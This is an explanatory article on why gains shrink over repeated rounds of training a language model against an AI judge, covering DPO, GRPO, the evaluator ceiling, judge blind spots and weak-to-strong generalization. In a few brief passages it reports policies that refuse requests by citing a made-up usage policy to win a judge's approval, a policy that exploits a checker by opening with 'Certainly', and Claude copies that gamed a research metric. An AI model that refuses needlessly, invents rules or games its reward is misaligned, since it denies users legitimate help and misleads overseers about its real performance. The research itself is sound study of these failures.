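# Diminishing returns in repeated AI-feedback training, and when to upgrade the judge

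## How training in rounds with an AI judge works

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. After pretraining, it can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides into three kinds of training. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good example answers. Preference fine-tuning pushes it towards answers that people, or models standing in for people, rate higher. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a calculation or code that must pass tests.

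Developers use training in rounds with an AI judge mostly in preference fine-tuning, for requests such as a letter of condolence, where no program can check whether the answer is good. The language model being trained is called the policy, and the judge is the model that scores or compares the policy's answers. A round is one cycle of sampling answers, judging them and updating the policy. The gain usually shrinks from one round to the next. One possible reason is that the policy is nearing the best it can reach by training against that judge. If so, a developer would do better to spend money on upgrading the judge than on more rounds.

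### One round, from prompt to update

The policy writes several answers to a prompt such as "Explain to a ten-year-old why the Moon changes shape over a month". The answers differ because the software picks each word at random, using the probabilities the policy assigns. In an example with four answers, Answer A is lively and explains clearly that the Sun always lights half of the Moon and that people on Earth see the lit half from a changing angle. Answer B is just as lively but attributes the change to the Earth's shadow, a common mistake. Answer C is correct but dull. Answer D goes off topic and discusses tides.

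The judge receives the prompt with each answer and returns a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used whole numbers from 0 to 9. Suppose the judge misses the mistake in B and gives A an 8, B a 7, C a 6 and D a 3. These scores are invented, but real systems do the arithmetic below. A judge can also compare two answers at a time and name the better one. Comparing every pair takes more computing, since four answers make six pairs and eight make 28, so Liu and colleagues mostly used single scores.

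The developer then turns the verdicts into rewards or into pairs of one preferred and one rejected answer, and adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The next round starts with new answers from the updated policy.

A judge that gives every answer the same score is useless for this purpose, even if that score is defensible. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore assesses judges by counting how many pairs of answers to a prompt get identical rewards, and in how many groups every answer gets the same reward. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. If a judge assigns a 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the answer's score is 7.4.

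### Reward models and prompted judges

A reward model is a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers with a label for the better one, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the numbers to the probability of a preference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards. If A's reward is one point higher, A wins 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, A wins 88% of the time. Only the difference matters, so a reward of 5 means nothing by itself. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all the preferences unchanged.

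A prompted judge is a general language model given plain-language instructions, often with a rubric (a list of criteria for the task). It may write out its reasoning before its verdict. Prompted judges and reward models now overlap, since many developers also fine-tune a language model to write verdicts as text and call the result a generative reward model.

### Three ways to update the policy

The simplest method is to filter and fine-tune. The developer sets a minimum score, discards the answers below it and trains the policy to imitate the rest. With a minimum of 7, the policy would learn equally from A and B, and C's correct explanation would be discarded. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), describes the method for tasks with a known right answer. It distinguishes between sampling answers once from the starting model and sampling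 new ones from the current policy. Fresh sampling keeps improving the policy later in training, when it has moved well away from the starting model, which is the basic reason to train in rounds.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs and needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

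where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the policy back. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on the pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for one fixed batch of pairs. Iterative DPO repeats it, with new answers and new verdicts each time.

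Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the current policy's answers, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers that the reward model scores accurately, and stops it from collapsing into a single high-scoring reply. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out because it did not improve their results.

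A common algorithm for the update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group. The four Moon answers average 6, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so A gets +1.07, B +0.53, C 0 and D −1.60. The update therefore makes the wrong explanation more probable, while the dull but correct one, at 0, is neither reinforced nor discouraged.

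More rounds do not repair this. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution of the penalized objective:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

For a given judge, reference model and $\beta$, there is one best policy, which training can only approach. Suppose each round reaches its optimum and the developer then resets the reference to the latest policy. The exponents add up, so $k$ rounds against the same judge give $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k r(y)/\beta}$, up to the same scaling. A single round with the penalty divided by $k$ would give the same result. With $\beta = 1$, B's one-point lead over C multiplies its odds against C by 2.7 after one round and by 20 after three. Real training never reaches these optima exactly, but extra rounds still push the policy further toward responses the judge scores highly, without correcting those scores.

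Round counts are hard to compare across methods because rounds differ in size. A round of DPO may cover tens of thousands of prompts. In GRPO, every step includes sampling, judging and updating the model, so the 1,200 steps that Liu and colleagues ran were 1,200 small rounds.

### Win rates and gold-standard judges

Developers often report progress as a win rate, the share of prompts on which an evaluator prefers the policy's answer to that of a fixed opponent. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) used 805 instructions and an older OpenAI model as the opponent. With that many prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point gain between rounds could easily be luck. The researchers also used the same model to give the training feedback and pick the winners, and they acknowledge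 that such a win rate measures how well a policy fits the evaluator's preferences.

Developers want to improve true quality, meaning how good the answers are by the standard the training is meant to serve. Human ratings come closer to it but are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a gold-standard judge instead, a stronger model that stands in for true quality and is never used to reward the policy. The set-up comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes that study as replacing human annotators with a fixed gold reward model and tracking that model's score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

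In a recent version of this setup, Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold-standard judge. It labelled about 164,000 examples, which the researchers used to train much smaller judges, and those judges then rewarded the policies. At the end, gpt-oss-120b graded the policies on 1,000 prompts that weren't used to train them. Because the smaller judges and the policies both have gpt-oss-120b's judgments as their target, the researchers can measure how far either is from it at any time. But gpt-oss-120b is also a model, and its judgments can be wrong. Some policies earned high gold scores by refusing the request and citing a made-up usage policy.

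### From Constitutional AI to current practice

AI judges were introduced into preference training to replace human labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes an attempt to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The model being trained wrote two answers to a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply. A second language model received the conversation, one of 16 written principles and the two answers as a multiple-choice question, and its probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" became the label. The team collected 182,831 comparisons this way, added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning against it. Human raters found the resulting assistant more harmless than models trained on human labels alone.

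All the labels in that project were made before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model stayed the same while the policy changed. Bai and colleagues suspected that it helped to start the policy from the same model that had written the labelled answers, because the policy's early output then resembled the reward model's training data. As training continues, the policy's output resembles that data less.

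The method spread quickly to openly available models, and some of its early success came from using a stronger model for feedback than for imitation. Sharma and colleagues noticed that popular recipes first had the policy imitate GPT-3.5 and then used feedback from the stronger GPT-4. When they had the policy imitate GPT-4 directly, with no feedback stage, the results matched or beat the full recipe on every base model they tried. Imitating a strong model can therefore help more than using it as a judge, but a laboratory training its own best model may have no stronger model to imitate.

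Reports from AI laboratories in 2026 show AI judges as an ordinary part of post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its models, describes using GRPO with rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the company has replaced reward models that return only a number with rubrics and a generative reward model. The policy itself acts as the judge, and the company needs only a small set of human annotations. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on another open model, describes a generative reward model that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer, so the reward is a kind of win rate. For research reports, a judge uses a rubric to mark each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

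People are still part of the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes post-training the model towards the values in a written constitution, and also mentions paid workers who choose between answers.

### Revising one answer is a different process

*Constitutional AI* also describes a loop that is easy to confuse with training in rounds. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers had a model write an answer, then criticize it against a principle and rewrite it four times. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Later revisions sometimes helped further, but less obviously. A reward model trained on human labels scored each successive revision higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness.

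The gains from repeated revision also shrink, but revision doesn't change the model's weights. Given the same prompt again, the model would start from the same poor first draft. The improvement became part of a policy only when Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the revised answers. Revision can therefore supply better answers for a round of training, but if the gains level off after the third rewrite, that isn't evidence about what a third round of training would do.

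### Another round or a better judge

After any round, a developer can run another with the same judge or switch to a better one. Figures from Liu and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the compute each option needs. They trained each policy on 32 GPUs and used another 32 to run a judge that reasons before scoring. With this setup, 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so 100 more steps would take about 640 GPU-hours. Training such a judge took two or three passes over its training data and then 100 to 200 steps of reinforcement learning, for a total of between 800 and 1,500 GPU-hours, not counting the labels. That is about as much compute as 125 to 240 more policy steps. The judge also increased the compute needed for every later policy step, because running it took half the GPUs.

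The judge's score is the easiest evidence to get for this choice, but it is not enough to decide it. If the average score on the Moon prompt rises from 6 to 7 in the next round, that could mean the policy is writing more answers like A or more like B. The score also can't be used to compare judges. Suppose the developer installs a better judge that detects the mistake in B and gives it a 2. The average for the same four answers drops from 6 to 4.75, although the policy has not changed.

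The evidence has to come from outside the training loop: human raters, tasks with checkable answers, or a stronger model that was not used to produce the rewards. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, for example, uses a judge with 3 or 20 billion parameters during training and gpt-oss-120b only to grade the finished policies.

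## What the evaluator ceiling is

The evaluator ceiling is the highest true quality that training against a given judge can reach, however many rounds the developer runs. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true quality of a policy $\pi$, averaged over the prompts and over the policy's answers to them. Training starts from a policy $\pi_0$ and produces $\pi_1$, $\pi_2$ and so on, always with the same judge. The ceiling is

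$$C = \sup_{k \ge 0} J(\pi_k),$$

the highest value that true quality attains or approaches. If quality rises for a while and then falls, the ceiling is the peak. It depends on the starting policy, the prompts and the update method as well as on the judge.

The Moon prompt shows why the method matters. The judge gave the correct Answer A an 8 and the mistaken Answer B a 7. Under the exponential formula for repeated rounds, A gains on B every round, so the policy eventually gives A almost always. The judge's mistake about B slows training on this prompt but does not limit it. If the developer instead filters with a minimum score of 7, A and B both pass in every round, and half the answers stay wrong. If the judge had given B a 9, the policy trained under the exponential formula would eventually give B almost always.

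### The scoring scale and the judge's own answers

The ceiling is different from the top of the scoring scale. A policy can earn full marks for poor work, as Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums with decimal numbers. They altered an accurate answer checker so that it also accepted wrong answers close to the right one. By about the 50th training step, it was accepting nearly all the wrong answers the policy produced. Almost every answer then got the full reward, which left little to learn from, and true accuracy stalled below the level the same models reached with the accurate checker. Conversely, a strict judge may never give more than a 7, even to a perfect answer, and a policy trained against it could become perfect with an average score of 7.

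The evaluator ceiling is also often confused with the quality of the answers the judge could write. That quality would be the limit if the policy learned by copying the judge, but a score only has to separate better answers from worse ones. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, which is about training strong models with help from weaker ones. They point out that ordinary imitation makes the weak teacher the target and can impose the teacher's limits on the student. They instead rewarded the student's own answers with a verifier and used the teacher only to amplify changes that the verifier already supported. Their students learned faster and outperformed their teachers.

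### What a judge adds in one round

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a judge's scores can improve a model's answers before any training takes place. Their measure is the generation-verification gap:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat u_g)]) - J(f)$$

Here $f$ is the model that writes the answers and $g$ is the judge. $J(f)$ is the average true quality of the answers, which on a mathematics test is the share that are correct. The judge's score, $\hat u_g$, is a substitute for true quality. The function $w$ turns each score into a weight. For filtering, the weight is 1 at or above the minimum score and 0 below it. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, it is $e^{\hat u_g/\beta}$. $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ is the distribution we get by multiplying the probability of each answer by its weight and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

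If the four Moon answers are equally likely, and A and C are correct while B and D are wrong, $J(f)$ is 50%. A minimum score of 7 keeps A and B, of which half are correct, so the gap is zero. A minimum of 6 keeps A, B and C, of which 67% are correct, so the gap is 17 percentage points. With a minimum of 6, the better judge that gives B a 2 would keep only A and C, for a gap of 50 points.

The policy gets this improvement only if the update reproduces the filtered distribution. Song and colleagues show that the real gain is at least the gap minus the update's error. They also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement, because a model already at 99% accuracy can't gain more than one percentage point.

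Their experiments used Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had only been pretrained. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question, and a judge gave one verdict on each answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the smallest models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers with most methods, while larger ones typically gained a few points. Some judging methods lowered accuracy. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model fell from 63.9% to 58.3% when verdicts were one word long and only the top-scored fifth of answers was kept.

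Song and colleagues then varied the writer and the judge separately, within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. With the writer fixed, the gap grew with the judge's capacity, measured by pretraining compute. The gap shrank when the judge was fixed and the writer's capacity grew, because a stronger writer's errors were harder to detect. When a small model judged a larger one, there was sometimes no gain. This suggests that a judge becomes less useful as its policy improves, although the experiment compared different models rather than one policy at different stages of training. When they trained models in rounds on the models' own verdicts, the gap nearly vanished after two or three rounds, which could have several causes.

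Some tasks had almost no gap from the start. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41.5% correctly, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts changed its accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. The researchers' explanation is that a model either learned the fact or didn't, so checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that this depends on how often the model has been trained on the fact. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognize a correct answer before they could produce it, and in most of them this gap closed with more training. The same pattern appeared in commercial models. For basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right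 score half the time, accepted it 80% of the time when asked to check it, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If those rates held for the model's own answers, one round of filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. However, the researchers supplied the wrong scores in this test, and the model might find its own wrong guesses harder to reject.

On 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only a few of the largest models gained from judging their own answers, even though checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering by its own verdicts raised this to 25.8%. The 7-billion-parameter version, which solved 2.1%, gained nothing from filtering, and neither did the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3. Even when a task is easy to check in principle, the judge must be able to do the checking. If it can, training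 against its verdicts can lead to much better answers than it usually writes itself.

### Why random errors impose no ceiling

The gap describes one round. A simple model of filtering shows what happens over many. Suppose the judge passes a correct answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$, and that its errors are random, so it could pass an answer today and reject the same answer tomorrow. The policy then learns to reproduce the answers that passed. If $p_k$ is the share of correct answers after $k$ rounds, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $a/b$:

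$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

Suppose the judge passes 80% of correct answers ($a = 0.8$) and 40% of wrong ones ($b = 0.4$). Out of 100 answers, 60 are correct at the start. The judge passes 48 of those and 16 of the 40 wrong ones, so 75% of the answers that pass are correct. The next two rounds bring accuracy to 86% and 92%, and after ten rounds it is 99.9%. Accuracy eventually approaches 100% with any judge whose $a$ is greater than $b$, even one that makes this many errors.

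*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for an idealized version of GRPO. In this model, accuracy tends to 100% when $a$ exceeds $b$, does not change when they are equal and tends to zero when $b$ is larger. As long as $a$ exceeds $b$, noise affects only the speed of training, and a judge with $a - b = 0.5$ needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. In experiments on Python programming with a 3-billion-parameter model and artificial noise, accuracy switched from improving to declining where $a$ equals $b$, as predicted.

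Real training has a limited number of steps, so slower learning can still mean a worse final model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, lists the scores from those experiments at $a - b = 0.3$. The model reached 20.8 with clean rewards, 16.0 when most of the errors were rejections of correct programs, and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones. A developer who saw only the final scores might mistake slow progress for a ceiling.

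### How consistent errors create one

Now suppose the judge favours wrong answers on 10% of the prompts, perhaps because they concern a subject it gets wrong. On those prompts it passes correct answers with probability 0.4 and wrong ones with probability 0.8, so $a/b$ is 0.5 and each round halves the odds of a correct answer.

| Rounds completed | Accuracy on the other 90% of prompts | Accuracy on the misjudged 10% | Overall accuracy |
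|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 42.9% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 85.7% | 27.3% | 79.9% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 15.8% | 84.7% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Overall accuracy rises by 11.8 points, then 8.1, then 4.8, and approaches 90%. Meanwhile, the judge's pass rate rises from 63% to 80%. It ends at 80% on both groups of prompts, so it doesn't show that the policy is right on one group and wrong on the other. The calculation doesn't depend on how well the judge could answer the prompts itself.

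Small changes to the example move the ceiling. If the judge merely couldn't tell right from wrong on the 10% of prompts, accuracy there would stay at 60% and the overall limit would be 96%. The ceiling also depends on the starting policy. With the judge in the table, a policy that begins at 95% accuracy on all prompts reaches its ceiling of 97.1% after two rounds, then declines towards 90%. The developer would have to stop training after the second round to keep the 97.1%.

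The limit is even stricter if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer. In the example with 100 answers, 48 correct and 16 wrong ones passed the first round. All 64 would then pass every later round, and accuracy would stay at 75%. If the judge's errors were random instead, the same pass rates could lead to 100%.

Large language models behave more like the judge with fixed verdicts. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models judge eight answers to each question 64 times. The bigger models' verdicts on most answers hardly ever changed. Asking such a judge again mostly repeats its errors. So the ceiling depends on the errors a judge makes consistently, and is hard to estimate from the judge's overall error rate.

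*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves this kind of convergence in a simple setting, linear regression, where the model being trained is an estimate of some unknown numbers. Repeatedly retraining on data filtered by a verifier improves the estimate at first by removing random variation. In the long run, the estimate converges to the verifier's own values for those numbers, including any bias, so in this special case the ceiling is the same as the judge's own answer.

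The filtering example makes several idealized assumptions:

- **Perfect updates.** The policy reproduces the filtered answers exactly, so no gain is lost in training.
- **Some correct answers in every sample.** If the policy never produces a correct answer to a prompt, the odds are zero, and multiplying zero by $a/b$ leaves it at zero. Rad and colleagues find the same barrier in their model of GRPO. Even a perfect judge cannot raise accuracy on such a prompt.
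- **Constant pass rates.** The values of $a$ and $b$ stay the same as the policy changes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge's rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger.
- **Separate prompts.** What the policy learns on one prompt has no effect on another.

The last assumption can make the ceiling look too low. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test. It reached 75.9% with accurate rewards. What it learned from the other 60% of the questions evidently carried over. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards. Carry-over can also spread an error if the misjudged answers share a feature that the policy can learn to reproduce.

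### Blind spots in real judges

A blind spot is a kind of error that the judge consistently accepts or prefers. Egashira and colleagues compared blind spots with random errors by adding each to an accurate checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", even if the sum was wrong, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for the accurate checker. The policy had learned to open with that word, so improving its arithmetic earned little extra reward. Some other trigger words caused accuracy to collapse.

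Consistently rejecting correct answers did much less harm. When the checker rejected correct answers in one common mathematical format, the policy switched to another format and reached similar accuracy. The ceiling therefore depends mostly on the wrong answers that a judge accepts.

Naturally occurring errors can have the same effect. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested both artificial noise and a real judge. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, randomly reversing the rewards for up to 15% of answer groups lowered scores by less than 2 points. Training with a 4-billion-parameter judge, however, plateaued, with a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter judge.

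Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how the blind spot changes with the strength of the two models. They studied cascades, which save money by having a cheap model answer first and calling an expensive one only if a judge rejects the answer. Their blind-spot rate, $b$ in the filtering example, is the share of the cheap model's wrong answers that the judge accepts. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, which the researchers used only for measurement.

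With OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini judging grade-school problems, the blind-spot rate rose from 12% for a student with half a billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion, and didn't rise further at 32 billion. Stronger students made fewer errors, but the ones they made were more convincing. On harder problems, where a 7-billion-parameter student got 39% wrong, gpt-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while gpt-4.1, a stronger judge, accepted only about 5%.

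These figures give a rough idea of what each judge could contribute to training. Even if gpt-4o-mini passed every correct answer, one round of filtering would raise the student's accuracy from 61% to at most 79%. The stronger gpt-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, including some correct ones, which implies that it passed about 85% of the correct answers. Filtering with it would raise accuracy to about 96%. If the judges' verdicts are fixed, these are also the limits for further rounds. Rejecting correct answers is expensive in a cascade, where each rejection triggers a call to the more expensive model, but in training the developer only has to sample replacements.

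The same researchers tried to improve a 7-billion-parameter student by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's corrections of answers the judge had rejected, but this made the student worse. The share of wrong answers reaching users varied between 14% and 32%, while the estimate based on the judge's verdicts stayed near 3%. This was a single training run, but chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

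Rajput and colleagues also propose a formula for the error that would remain if such training worked. Corrections reach only the errors that the judge detects, so the final error should be at most about $q_0\beta_0$, where $q_0$ is the student's initial error rate and $\beta_0$ is the initial blind-spot rate. In a simulation with a simple classifier, $q_0\beta_0$ was 33%, and the error levelled off at 25% because some learning carried over to undetected errors. No real language model in their experiments improved, so only theory and simulation support the formula so far.

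A blind spot may also be too small, or too far from the policy's current level, to matter in a short training run. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models to write programs, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a newer set of about 105 per task. A wrong program that passes the original tests passes them every time, so the error in its reward doesn't average out. In the main experiment, nearly half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones had real bugs. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but after 400 steps the two versions of the main model differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. The share of false passes hadn't grown during training, so the policy did not seem to be learning to exploit the weak tests. Zhang makes no prediction for larger models or longer training.

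Blind spots can also come from outdated knowledge. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed fact, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A model like this would keep rewarding outdated answers if used as a judge.

### Students that surpass a weaker supervisor

A strong model can learn to outperform a weak supervisor, so a judge's own ability is not the limit. Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023 by fine-tuning a weak model on a task, having it label examples, and training a stronger model on those labels alone. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level student recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between itself and a GPT-2-level supervisor. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains that the weak model's imperfect labels draw out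 abilities the strong model already has. The test was demanding because the student was trained to match the weak model's answers, including its mistakes, rather than to earn high scores from it as a judge.

Researchers usually report such results as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student with weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{student with correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

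A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) describes the upper point as performance reachable only with true labels. This upper limit is the student's potential, which is different from the evaluator ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) doesn't show whether more training with the same supervisor would help. Suppose the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student reaches 75% with the supervisor's labels, and it would reach 80% with correct ones. The PGR is 0.75. If the highest accuracy attainable with this supervisor is 75%, more training would gain nothing. If it is 79%, more training could add up to four percentage points, but the current PGR would still be 0.75.

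A recent Anthropic experiment, described in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, shows how much the training method matters when the two models stay the same. The student was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and the supervisor an older one with half a billion. Two human researchers spent seven days refining known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Several copies of Claude then worked for another five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The student came close to its potential despite the weak supervisor, at least on that dataset. Anthropic also found that the copies of Claude had gamed the measure in unexpected ways, and according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results "vanished in production".

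The newest theoretical work explains why some of a supervisor's errors limit the student and others don't. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that learn a linear function of fixed features. Such a student can copy only errors that its features can represent, and it filters out the rest. In the simplest version of their model,

$$\text{student's error} = \text{error with correct labels} + \text{inherited part of the supervisor's error}.$$

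They construct two situations in which the supervisors are equally accurate, with an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. This would happen if, for example, the student had an error of 2 even when trained on correct labels, and the supervisor's error consisted of two parts, 4 and 1. A student that inherits only the smaller part has an error of 3, which is lower than its supervisor's. If it inherits only the larger part, its error is 6, which is higher. With errors in place of scores, the PGR is 0.67 in the first situation and −0.33 in the second.

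Choosing the supervisor with the fewest errors can therefore be the wrong decision. Li and Cai also prove that developers cannot always determine which supervisor to favour from unlabelled data, however much they have. In one of their examples, two supervisors and their students give exactly the same answers in two possible worlds, but a different supervisor deserves more weight in each. The developer needs examples with known correct answers to tell which world they are in.

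## The assumption that each round closes a fixed share of the gap

Developers rarely know a judge's blind spots in advance, but they usually have a short list of scores, one per round, from human raters or a gold-standard judge. The simplest way to estimate the evaluator ceiling from these scores is to assume that each round closes the same share of the remaining gap. If a policy starts at 50, the ceiling is 75 and each round closes 40% of the gap, the first round adds 10 points, the second 6 and the third 3.6.

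### Estimating the ceiling from three scores

Let $Q_n$ be true quality after $n$ rounds, $C$ the ceiling and $f$ the gap-closing fraction, a number between 0 and 1. The assumption is

$$Q_{n+1} = Q_n + f\,(C - Q_n).$$

Each round therefore multiplies the gap by $1-f$, and after $n$ rounds

$$Q_n = C - (C - Q_0)(1-f)^n.$$

To come within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the ceiling, training needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln\big((C-Q_0)/\varepsilon\big)}{-\ln(1-f)}$$

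rounds. In the example, coming within one point takes 6.3 rounds, so seven in practice. Halving the tolerance adds only about 1.4 rounds.

Three scores are enough to work out both unknowns. If the first gain is $d_1$ and the second is $d_2$, then

$$f = 1 - \frac{d_2}{d_1}, \qquad C = Q_0 + \frac{d_1}{f}.$$

Scores of 50, 60 and 66 give gains of 10 and 6, so $f$ is 0.4 and $C$ is 75. A change of one point in the last score alters the forecast a great deal:

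| Third score | $f$ | Estimated ceiling | Points still to gain | Total rounds to come within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.5 | 70 | 5 | 5 |
| 66 | 0.4 | 75 | 9 | 7 |
| 67 | 0.3 | 83.3 | 16.3 | 10 |

A developer who measured a win rate of 65% might stop, while one who measured 67% might plan eight more rounds. That difference could easily be due to chance, because a win rate on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points.

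A small error in the third score shifts the estimated ceiling by $1/f^2$ times as much, which is about 6 times when $f$ is 0.4 and 25 times when it is 0.2. The estimate is therefore least reliable when progress is slow. If the errors in all three scores are independent, each with a standard error of 1.8 points, the estimated ceiling of 75 has a standard error of roughly 18 points. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 60,000 prompts per score. Testing every policy on the same prompts helps because some of the errors then cancel.

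More rounds also improve the estimate of the ceiling, but mainly once the curve has begun to flatten. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning generally, a fitted ceiling is unreliable unless the run is long enough to level off. Most of its runs covered only the early part of the curve, so the study used the gain per tenfold increase in compute instead. A developer who wants to know the ceiling to avoid wasted rounds has the same problem, because the estimate becomes reliable only after training has already reached much of the plateau.

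### The solver–verifier model

The fixed-share formula describes a curve without explaining it. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same kind of curve from assumptions about why progress slows. There, one model is both policy and judge. It writes 16 answers to a question, scores them, discards those below a threshold and picks the remaining answer with the lowest uncertainty per token. Training then makes the picked answers more probable.

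The uncertainty of an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. $U_s$ is the average uncertainty of the model's ordinary answers (the "solver"), and $U_v$ is that of the picked answers (the "verifier"). Lower uncertainty is meant to indicate better answers. The gap $G = U_s - U_v$ corresponds to Song and colleagues' generation-verification gap, with uncertainty in place of accuracy.

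The model assumes that the gap drives improvement in both:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E.$$

Here $t$ counts epochs, or passes through the training questions. $E$ is a driving force that grows with $G$ and is zero when there is no gap. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the solver and the verifier respond to it ($\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty). Because $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the solver catches up, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

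$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -(\alpha-\beta)E.$$

Sun and colleagues then replace $E$ with a straight line, $E \approx kG - b$. The solution is an exponential decay towards a final gap of $b/k$:

$$G(t) = \frac{b}{k} + \Big(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\Big)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}.$$

The solver's uncertainty decays at the same rate, towards the limit

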